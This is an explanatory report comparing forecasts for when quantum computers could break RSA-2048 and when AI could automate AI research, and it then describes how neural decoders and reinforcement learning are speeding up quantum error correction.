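The experts disagreed widely. Seven of the 26 put the chance of a CRQC within ten years at 5% or less, while six put it above 70%, according to Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?* They agreed more about the chance within 20 years, which 24 of them put at about 50% or higher and nearly half put above 99%.

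The experts have been much more doubtful about the next five years. Their average estimate of the chance within five years was 6% in 2022 and 11% in 2023, according to the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary*, and about 14% in 2024, according to Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*. The ten-year average rose from 27% in 2022 to 31% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. All these averages use the top end of the probability range each expert chose.

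Some of that rise occurs because the ten-year window ends later each year, in 2032 for the 2022 survey and in 2035 for the 2025 survey. An expert who never changed her mind would still give a higher number each year. The chances experts gave for a fixed date in the mid-2030s fell in 2022 and 2023 from their 2019 to 2021 levels, and have since recovered. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip partly to tighter venture capital and paused research during the pandemic.

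Ivezic doubts that the panel is large enough to support precise conclusions. It had 37 members in 2023, 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025, when none was based in China. He argues that two or three people changing their answers could move the average noticeably. The arithmetic only partly supports him. Moving one expert from the 5–30% option to the middle one raises the upper average by about 1.5 points, so the latest 15-point jump would take ten such moves. But the panel's membership also changed. The number of experts who put the ten-year chance at about 50% or more went from 10 of 32 to 13 of 26, and groups this small could differ by that much by chance.

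His objection about timing is harder to answer, because the survey closed before Iceberg Quantum, Google and Oratomic published their lower resource estimates in early 2026. The same experts might give earlier dates now.

EvolutionQ sells quantum-safe products, as disclosed in the 2024 edition, and Ivezic runs a quantum security consultancy. The experts mostly work on quantum computing, so they know the field but also have a reason to be hopeful about it.

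### Models of hardware progress

Project Eleven (2026), a company that builds post-quantum tools for blockchains, published a model in May with a baseline date of 2033, an optimistic date of 2030 and a pessimistic date of 2042. Its announcement gave no probabilities for these scenarios, so 2042 isn't necessarily the latest possible date. The company invites others to put their own assumptions into the model. An early date is good for its business, and its judgment of progress has drawn criticism. Gidney dismissed a submission to its QDay Prize, a contest meant to raise awareness of the threat, as no measure of quantum progress.

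A second model gives later dates. Gershteyn and Alber (2026), in *Quantum Horizon*, estimate about a one-in-six chance of a CRQC by 2035, nearly 30% by 2040 and about 60% by 2050. Their affiliations include a biomedical foundation and an AI company, and they seem to have less at stake than most forecasters cited here.

They ran a simulation many thousands of times, drawing the inputs at random from set ranges. In the simulation, the number of physical qubits on the best machine doubles every 1 to 2.5 years, and the number needed to break a 256-bit elliptic curve halves every 4 to 20 years. Once the best machine has enough physical qubits, builders need another 2 to 12 years to turn them into a working fault-tolerant machine.

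We can calculate the two extremes by hand. Going from about 1,100 qubits today to the 500,000 in Google's estimate takes almost nine doublings. With the fastest settings, hardware gains and falling requirements together close the gap in seven years, and the two-year lag moves the date to about 2035. With the slowest settings, closing the gap takes nearly 20 years and the lag adds 12, so the date is about 2058. The full simulation also includes starting requirements of up to about 320 million qubits, and its results center near 2052.

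Gershteyn and Alber then give this result and the expert surveys equal weight. The surveys center on 2038 to 2040, so the combined forecast has two peaks, and its median of about 2046 falls in the unlikely years between them. The chance of such a quantum computer by 2035 is about 8% if the surveys get a quarter of the weight and about 24% if they get three quarters.

The model seems to let requirements fall too slowly. The leading estimate for breaking RSA-2048 fell twentyfold between 2019 and 2025, halving about every 17 months, but the model allows a halving every four years at the fastest. Gidney thinks another tenfold cut would need different hardware, which is some reason to expect a slowdown. Still, the model would give earlier dates if it let requirements fall at even half their past speed.

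According to Ivezic, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which has no product to sell, expects a CRQC within 15 years, and possibly within ten if the newer error-correcting codes work out.

### Company plans and personal judgments

*Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) converts the published plans of three hardware companies into dates for breaking RSA-2048: 2028 for QuEra, 2033 for IonQ and 2034 for IBM. It calls these plans overly optimistic, especially QuEra's. On QuEra's plan, quantum computers would overtake ordinary ones at factoring in 2026, which they are nowhere near doing.

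IBM aims to have a large fault-tolerant machine by 2029, according to KPMG's *Q-Day* (2026). The planned machine would have 200 logical qubits, about a seventh of what Gidney's circuit for RSA-2048 needs, so IBM could meet its target and still be years from a CRQC.

Companies write such plans partly for investors. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, Aaronson distinguishes firms trying to solve the real technical problems, some with amazing progress, from firms that have focused on selling shares at very high valuations. Dates from the first group deserve more weight, though those firms also need funding.

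Aaronson's change of tone has attracted attention because he spent two decades playing down such claims. In *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, published in late April 2026, he reported that some of the most reputable people in quantum hardware and error correction now tell him a machine able to break deployed encryption should be possible by around 2029. He trusts their judgment on this over his own, but allows that they may be too optimistic and adds, "I'm not a timing guy." Three weeks earlier, in *Before we start on quantum* (2026), he compared himself to a man who is asked about wolf sightings every week for twenty years, always says he sees none, and is accused of crying wolf when he finally points to one.

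This is evidence that well-informed people take 2029 seriously. It is weaker evidence that the date is right, because he doesn't name them or give their reasoning, and people who build quantum computers have often been too optimistic.

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein was earlier than most in giving similar dates. In slides from 2023, which Bernstein (2026) recalls, he estimated a 50% chance that a secret quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2029, and the same chance that a public one would by 2032. He warned that forecasters commonly ignore advances in algorithms, and the fall in resource estimates since then has proved him right. Bernstein designs post-quantum systems, so he too has a stake in the subject. His idea of a secret machine has some support. Most of the 22 experts who commented on covert research in the latest Global Risk Institute survey thought it could shift the timeline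 by two years or more.

Opinion outside the field is just as divided. The consultancy Forrester's *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely* projects a CRQC by 2030. Forrester sells advice to companies that would have to prepare for one. On the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lance Fortnow wished for a prediction market on when someone will factor the RSA challenge numbers, so he could make money betting against it happening soon.

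### Prediction markets

Metaculus already has something close to Fortnow's market. In *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one)*, forecasters predict when a quantum computer will first factor one of the RSA numbers, a published list of challenges. In November 2026 its 136 forecasters gave March 2035. Earlier, when 99 people had answered, the median was May 2039, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2032 to 2053. Any number on the list counts, and some are far smaller than RSA-2048, so the date for RSA-2048 should be later.

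Manifold, where people bet with play money, has several markets closer to the question. One, *In what year will a quantum computer factor the RSA-2048 challenge number?*, requires a peer-reviewed paper, which could delay the recorded date. Another, *Q-Day before 2030?*, also counts a machine that can break elliptic curves, and stood at 18% in May 2026. A third, *Will the prime factors of RSA-2048 be known before 2030?*, stood at 12% that month. The lower figure makes sense because someone would have to publish the factors, not just build a machine that could find them.

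Traders on the exchange Kalshi give higher probabilities, but for an easier goal. In their market, which Solflare lists as *When will the first useful quantum computer be developed?*, a quantum computer qualifies if it either breaks RSA-2048 or accurately simulates one of two biologically important molecules.

| Forecast | Before 2030 | By about 2035 | By about 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosca and Piani, surveys of 2024 (first column) and 2025 | up to about 14% | 28–49% | 51–70% |
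| Gershteyn and Alber, June 2026 | under 10% | about 17% | nearly 30% |
| Manifold, February and May 2026 | 18% (including elliptic curves) | 32% | 58% |
| Solflare, June 2026 (including chemistry) | 37% | 57% | 68% |

Manifold's prices for 2035 and 2040 fall inside the survey's ranges. That isn't strong confirmation, because the traders have probably read the survey, and the market on RSA-2048 is small.

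### How a forecast from 2020 has fared

Older forecasts show what can go wrong. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, wanted something firmer than expert opinion, so they collected data on 52 machines from 2003 to 2020. For superconducting machines, they took each new record for the number of physical qubits and for the error rate of two-qubit operations. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each, which assumes that both improve exponentially, and combined the two trends into an estimate of how many very reliable logical qubits a machine could support:

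N_L = N_P × [4 log(√10 p/q) / log(t/p) + 1]⁻²

Here N_P is the number of physical qubits, p is their error rate, t is the surface code's threshold of about 1%, and q is the acceptable error rate for a logical qubit, one in 10¹⁸. If p is 0.1%, the expression in brackets is 63, so one logical qubit takes 63², or about 4,000, physical qubits. Estimates at the time were that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 4,100 logical qubits, so the target was about 16 million physical qubits.

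To measure the uncertainty, they resampled their data 1,000 times and refitted the lines each time. The median date for reaching the target was 2050, and 90% of the dates fell between 2039 and 2058, which led to their headline result of a less than 5% chance before 2039. They considered even this optimistic, partly because the method combines the best qubit count with the best error rate, even though one machine may not have both. Experts in a survey they cite expected faster progress, and half thought a quantum computer would probably break RSA-2048 by 2035.

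Sevilla and Riedel's most outdated assumption is the number of physical qubits required. Gidney's 2025 design needs about one eighteenth as many at the same 0.1% error rate. If qubit counts double every two years, that change alone would bring the forecast forward by about eight years, moving the 5% point from 2039 to about 2031 and the median from 2050 to about 2042. Sevilla and Riedel also considered only superconducting machines using the surface code, while the largest set of logical qubits so far uses neutral atoms.

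The assumption of exponential progress has held up better for error rates than for qubit counts. Gidney notes that error rates have fallen from around 10% in 1996 to around 0.1%. IBM's Condor chip reached 1,121 qubits, but qubit counts have grown slowly on the chips with the best error correction.

They also put the chance of fault tolerance on superconducting hardware before 2026 at less than 5%. They defined fault tolerance as one logical qubit on their scale, and Google's 105-qubit chip from 2024 scores under 0.03 even if we assume an error rate of 0.1%. They were right by that definition, but Google had shown by then that error correction works below the threshold, which many people would have counted as the proof of concept.

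### Why deadlines come earlier than forecasts

Several of the best-known dates in this field are deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption, though people often repeat them as forecasts. In a May 2022 memorandum, the US president told the government to reduce as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035 (*Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers*, 2024). Under its 2024 draft plan, NIST would discourage use of the vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. The European Commission wants operators of critical infrastructure to finish switching by the end of 2030, and Canada wants its high-priority federal systems switched by the end of 2031. Google has set a deadline of 2029.

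Michele Mosca, who co-writes the yearly survey, has a rule for setting such dates. If the years the data must stay secret plus the years the switch will take exceed the years until a CRQC arrives, some of the data will be exposed. For example, if a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, changing its systems takes five, and a CRQC arrives in 2038, the hospital needed to start by 2023.

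Uncertainty about the arrival date moves the deadline earlier still. Suppose, hypothetically, that finishing the switch by a certain year costs $1 million more than waiting, and being caught unprepared costs $20 million. Finishing by then is worthwhile if the chance of a CRQC by that year is above 5%. The sensible deadline is therefore near the year when the forecast probability reaches 5%, which may be a decade or more before it reaches 50%.

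People who support early deadlines often say they don't expect a machine by then. In 2025, Gidney didn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he endorsed NIST's dates because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." Schneier (2026), a security expert, doubts that a useful quantum computer will exist anywhere near 2029, but he welcomed Google's date because it gives organizations practice in swapping one encryption method for another.

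A deadline can still be some evidence of what its author believes. One reader replied to Schneier that Google may not be able to completely rule out such a machine by then, and Google does know more than most about its own hardware. APNIC's *Don’t throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026), from the organization that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes a shift from a working assumption of 2035 to the possibility that RSA could be broken within five years. That goes further than Google's deadline alone would justify, since a company that saw only a 10% risk might choose the same year.

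In June 2026 President Trump signed executive orders for a quantum computer to be built by 2028, according to *'It's possible to meet these types of timelines'* (Hale, 2026). The date is a goal for builders and shouldn't be read as an official forecast of a CRQC in 2028, because a quantum computer that is useful to scientists could be far too small to break RSA-2048. Pressure on defenders has also grown. *Europol and US GAO Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Europol and the US Government Accountability Office both called in October for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography.

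### The case for much later, or never

A few respected researchers think large quantum computers will never work. The computer scientist Leonid Levin told Aaronson in April 2026 that he still considers the whole field a hoax and no experiment of the past 25 years has changed his mind. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that noise will prevent quantum computers from reaching the quality that error correction needs.

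More people accept the physics but doubt the engineering. The talk at PQCrypto 2025 listed the obstacles between Google's chip and a 20-million-qubit machine. Its builders would have to increase the number of qubits by a factor of about 200,000 and process more than 100 gigabytes of error data every second, fast enough to correct errors as they happen. They would also need some protection against cosmic rays, and either one enormous refrigerator or good connections between several. They may then run into problems that nobody has met yet.

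The requirement has since fallen to about a million qubits on that type of hardware, which is still nearly 10,000 times as many as Google has. If the number of qubits on Google's chips kept growing as slowly as it did between 2022 and 2024, it would reach a million in the 2070s. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Google spent those two years mainly on making its qubits better. Still, reaching a million qubits in the early 2030s would require much faster growth than Google's recent chips have shown.

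Recent experiments are stronger evidence against Levin's and Kalai's objections than against the engineers'. Larger codes should not help if noise makes error correction impossible, but they did help on Google's 2024 chip, where the distance-7 logical qubit lasted more than twice as long as the best physical qubit, and they have since helped on other groups' machines. Bernstein was already considering an objection in principle in 1994, when he heard Shor present his algorithm and wondered whether running it would take exponential amounts of energy. On the cr.yp.to blog (2025), he advises readers to disregard that argument and several newer ones against quantum computers breaking RSA-2048.

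None of these experiments shows that engineers can manufacture, cool and control a million qubits. Engineers also worry about surprises like the unexplained bursts of errors that Google's team found. Bill Coish, a physicist at McGill University who took part in the latest Global Risk Institute survey, reviewed the bottlenecks for each type of hardware and concluded that they are "primarily at the level of engineering" and that someone will probably break RSA within 15 to 20 years.

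Error rates and logical qubits are better measures of progress toward breaking RSA-2048 than the size of the numbers quantum computers have factored. Factoring even a small number with full error correction takes most of the components of a large machine, so the numbers factored could stay tiny for years while error rates and logical qubits steadily improve. Factoring 21 is therefore a poor test of whether to worry about RSA-2048, and Gidney calls the popular demand for it a gotcha.

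In a post to a NIST mailing list titled *$2050 that no quantum computer will break RSA2048 before 2050. Any takers?*, the cryptographer Mattsson (2023) offered this bet, and Bernstein, also a cryptographer, accepted it.

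## When do forecasters expect transformative AI?

AI forecasts changed much more during 2026 than quantum forecasts did. Some forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, years before most estimates for a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC). Fewer people have estimated numerically when AI will transform the wider economy, which is a separate question.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

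METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on software tasks and testing the model on the same tasks. A model with a time horizon of four hours completes about half the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can choose the horizon needed to automate a job and count the doublings left to reach it. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours, and automating all coding takes a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon has to grow 125-fold, or about seven doublings. That takes a little over three years at 5.5 months per doubling, or 28 months at four months per doubling.

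Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made this same change to his doubling time in April 2026. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists it as one reason his median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He also cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

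Nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an automated coder, and in August Lifland and colleagues doubted whether any finite horizon does. Horizons also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are about 20 times as long on software tasks with easily checked results as on METR's own tasks. On typical work inside AI companies, they are a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. At the faster doubling time, horizons take about 17 months to grow by a factor of 20.

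The trend is better supported than any one measurement. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* acknowledges that the error bars have grown along with the horizons, but gives the slope more weight than the latest figure. Epoch AI, a research group, fitted curves to four measures of AI capability and found that progress had sped up on three, apparently because of models that reason in steps before answering.

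### Measuring how much AI speeds up its own development

The AI Futures Project now gives more weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. In August, using the simplest version of its method, Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and set the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

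His starting value of 2 combines conflicting estimates. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed its own staff in April and got an average of 4. Starting from 4 would move the date to September 2027.

People may misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts that the Anthropic figure describes a real fourfold gain.

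Another approach is to count what people produce. In July, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic would mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula gives an overall uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The true figure could be lower if a line of code is worth less than it was before 2025, or higher if AI also helps with the rest of the job.

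### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, staffing and computing power. METR took no payment from the company.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures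 from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR leaves two explanations open. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It is much less certain of its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80%, and that guess applies only to the current pace. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

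Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of what it removed had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at a model called Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the data from released models. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on the unreleased models.

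Still, METR's staff had not expected to find a large acceleration, so they are less likely to have read one into the data. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July.

### From a speedup to a date

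On November 10, five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts based largely on it. They infer from the report that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. A rough calculation gives the same figure. The increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which added to 1 gives 1.7.

Speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold requires speeding up researchers' work by much more, because that work is only one of the inputs. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates what doubling progress would take. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. If each supplied half of past progress and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power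 for experiments. If these matter equally, results grow with the square root of the work, so tripling the results takes nine times as much work.

Cotra settles on a speedup of roughly ten for researchers, because discoveries take more work once the easiest have been made. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. But Redwood Research quotes an earlier Anthropic estimate that doubling progress would take about ten times the uplift observed then, or around 40 if that uplift was 4. Redwood considers that far too high. If Anthropic's earlier estimate was right, an uplift of 12 is too small to explain METR's result.

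Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to turn the speedup into a date for a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff reports of uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
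| Extend the growth in software uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |

The last method uses the group's model, which simulates many possible futures, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. The forecasters kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and looked at when the superhuman researcher arrived in those runs. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because the runs that met both conditions were accelerating more slowly.

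The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from the same company over the same short period. The February date is especially doubtful. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. The result therefore comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model, and its builders don't yet know why the model was wrong. They published quickly and warn of possible modeling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

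Overall, they judge that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, a large change from their earlier forecasts. By August, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an easier milestone, had moved to November 2027. Lifland's median had moved from 2032 to mid-2030 in April and then to January 2030 in August, when he still gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029. The METR report was the biggest reason for the November change, and the forecasters qualify its implications with "if they're right."

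Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit it later.

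### Why automated research could take longer

METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica points out that the findings may not carry over to more complex work. AI can greatly speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments while people still decide what to try. A superhuman AI researcher would also have to make those decisions, and the results of such decisions are rarely easy to check. It may take months to find out whether an experiment was the right choice.

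Computing power could also hold research back if some better algorithms emerge only at larger scales of training, a possibility Davidson raises. Even automated researchers would then have to wait for more chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which Davidson counts as evidence against this. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is.

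A reasonable range for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher is therefore 2027 to 2032, with the years before 2030 more likely than the years after. The early end is based on METR's estimate and the trends that follow from it. The late end allows for the possibility that judgment and originality improve more slowly than coding. There is also some chance that the date falls well beyond 2032. The range assumes no deliberate slowdown, though Lifland and colleagues are among those calling for one.

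### Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Surveys cover many more people, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. When the question was when all human occupations would become fully automatable, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. The dates are almost 70 years apart, although the two questions describe nearly the same event.

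That survey also predates most of the progress forecasters now argue about. Its 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in a similar survey a year before. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) described AI that matches human researchers on months-long projects as possible "in under a decade" if trends continued.

People who follow AI closely have recently underestimated how much it speeds up its own development. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The AI Futures Project derives a speedup of 1.7 times from METR's report. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from earlier in 2026, found that AI researchers were noticeably more productive but that it was too early to tell whether progress was accelerating.

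The AI Futures Project has a mixed record. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, the year they then thought most likely, though their medians were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's climb from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if growth in computing power and staff slows as Lifland and Kokotajlo expected. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Respondents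 to a 2025 forecasting survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite also overestimated the benchmark score, expecting 88% by the end of that year when the actual score was 81%, and underestimated revenue, expecting only about half of what the leading AI companies earned.

In February, the speedup of AI research from using AI was behind the scenario's schedule, but by November Lifland and colleagues estimated that it was five months ahead. Part of the shift may come from using different evidence, since the February comparison relied on the forecasters' own estimates and the November one used METR's.

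The underestimates of revenue and of AI's own speedup are a reason not to dismiss early dates just because they sound extreme. But forecasting revenue or test scores well doesn't show that someone can predict when AI will replace researchers, and nobody has a track record on that yet.

### From automated research to a changed economy

Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Both forecasts are about what AI could do, but transformative AI also requires people to use it.

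Transforming the economy takes longer than developing capable AI. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new AI record for working independently won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Much of the economy is also physical work, and factories, power stations and robots take time to build even if AI designs them.

The economic effect so far is small compared with the technical progress. Even an AI company with $100 billion in annual revenue would account for less than a thousandth of world output. Revenue understates the benefit to users, but an industrial revolution would be visible in total output and living standards, which none of the research measurements track.

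If AI research is automated in 2027 or 2028 and the results spread unusually fast, the economy could begin to change on that scale around 2030. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 is a rough guide to the slower end. Its respondents probably underestimated progress, but they were forecasting only what machines could do rather than when the economy would change. A range of 2030 to 2050 is reasonable for economy-wide transformation, though it is much less certain than the range for the research milestone because forecasters rarely date this change directly.

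## How much is AI speeding up the building of quantum computers?

AI already helps with much of the work of building a quantum computer. Neural networks correct errors, and other AI programs tune qubits, search for error-correcting codes and shorten circuits. Most of the measured gains save researchers' time or modestly reduce the size of the machine they have to build, and few remove an obstacle that was limiting the hardware.

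Saving researchers' time has a limited effect on the finishing date. Suppose a ten-year program consists of five years of thinking and design and five years of making and testing hardware. If AI makes the thinking and design five times faster, that work takes one year, and the whole program takes six. Even if it took no time at all, the hardware work would still take five years. AI could save more time only by reducing the hardware work as well. If better designs let the builders skip a fifth of it, the program would take five years instead of six.

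### Decoding errors

Decoders have to recognize patterns in the results of error checks, which neural networks do well. *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's AlphaQubit 2. For each check in each round, the network receives the result and whether it changed from the previous round. A change suggests an error nearby. The network then outputs the probability that all the errors together have flipped the logical qubit's value. It learns from billions of simulated examples with known answers, and further training on real data adapts it to a particular chip.

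The decoder also has to be fast. Superconducting qubits produce a new round of check results about every microsecond, and neutral atoms about every millisecond. At some gates the quantum computer must wait for the decoder's output, and more check results pile up during each wait. If the decoder processes results more slowly on average than they arrive, the delays grow exponentially.

The original AlphaQubit, from 2024, was accurate but slow, taking about 24 microseconds per round. The standard method, matching, pairs up changed checks that a single chain of errors could have caused. On Google's data, each increase of two in code distance cut errors by a factor of 2.18 with AlphaQubit and 2.04 with a good version of matching, according to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026).

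A compact version of AlphaQubit 2 takes less than a microsecond per round up to distance 11. In simulations at that distance, it makes about twice as many errors as the full version but fewer than the other decoders of that speed that the team tested. The full version reached distance 23 in simulation, with about seven logical errors per 100 billion rounds, and is fast enough for computers that use atoms or ions but not for superconducting chips. The simulations assumed better hardware than Google has now.

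This still falls short of Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048, which needs distance 25 and a control system that reacts within ten microseconds. Senior and colleagues report a delay of up to 500 microseconds between the last measurement and the answer, and they haven't yet tried to shorten it. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) divides the work so that a single AI chip could keep up at distance 25, but it trains its network only up to distance 7, so the network's accuracy at distance 25 is unknown.

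Ordinary decoders already work for the surface code, and Google used one in real time in 2024. Neural networks mainly add accuracy, so a smaller code can reach the same error rate. *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of a decoder called Cascade, which reached one logical error in a billion at distance 15. Plain matching needed distance 19, so Cascade would save about 40% of the physical qubits. The saving over the best ordinary methods is smaller. Each increase of two in distance cut errors by a factor of 8.4 with Cascade, 7.8 with an improved version of matching and 5.0 with plain matching.

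Neural decoders come closest to removing a bottleneck for codes where no ordinary decoder is both fast and accurate. One example is the color code, which makes some logical operations easier than the surface code does. Its fastest ordinary decoder, Chromobius, keeps up with superconducting qubits only at distance 3, whereas AlphaQubit 2 does so up to distance 9. Another approach uses a small neural network to correct common local errors before an ordinary decoder handles the rest. *Hierarchical Decoding for Quantum Error Correction* (2026) cites a color code test where this combination was about seven times faster than Chromobius alone and made 347 times fewer errors of one type.

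QLDPC codes matter more, because several of the smallest proposed machines depend on them and Google's researchers had objected that nobody had an efficient decoder for the ones in Iceberg Quantum's design. On IBM's gross code, at a physical error rate of 0.1%, Cascade made about 17 times fewer logical errors than Relay, a leading ordinary decoder. Tesseract, a much slower ordinary decoder, was about as accurate as Cascade.

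Cascade also showed that the gross code performs better than its distance suggests. A code's distance determines the smallest number of errors that can make it fail, but very few combinations of that many errors do. Most failures involve more errors, so as the hardware improves, the failure rate falls faster than the usual formula predicts. Weaker decoders hide this effect because they fail on errors that the code can correct. Resource estimates based on distance alone may therefore overstate how large a code needs to be.

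Cascade takes about 40 microseconds per round, which is fast enough for quantum computers built from atoms or ions but too slow for superconducting chips. *Fast and accurate neural triage decoding of ultra-high-rate quantum LDPC codes* (2026) adds that earlier neural decoders were unproven on codes that pack hundreds of logical qubits into one block. Decoding is therefore less of a bottleneck for QLDPC codes on slower hardware, at least in simulation.

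### Calibrating and controlling qubits

Every qubit needs precisely tuned control signals, and the right settings drift as temperatures and materials change. Researchers normally stop the machine to recalibrate it, but they can't do that during a computation that runs for days.

*Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a program that uses a quantum chip's error checks to learn how to tune it. The program makes small changes to more than a thousand settings at once, counts how often the checks signal an error, and moves the settings toward combinations that gave fewer signals. After experts had tuned the chip as well as they could, the program cut logical errors by about another 20%.

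A 20% reduction in logical errors would grow on a larger code. The tests were at distance 5, where the team's scaling rule implies that logical errors vary as the cube of the physical error rate, so a 20% reduction corresponds to physical errors about 7% rarer. At distance 25, logical errors vary as the 13th power, and the same reduction in physical errors would remove about 62% of them. Increasing the code distance by two would still remove more if each such step cuts errors tenfold.

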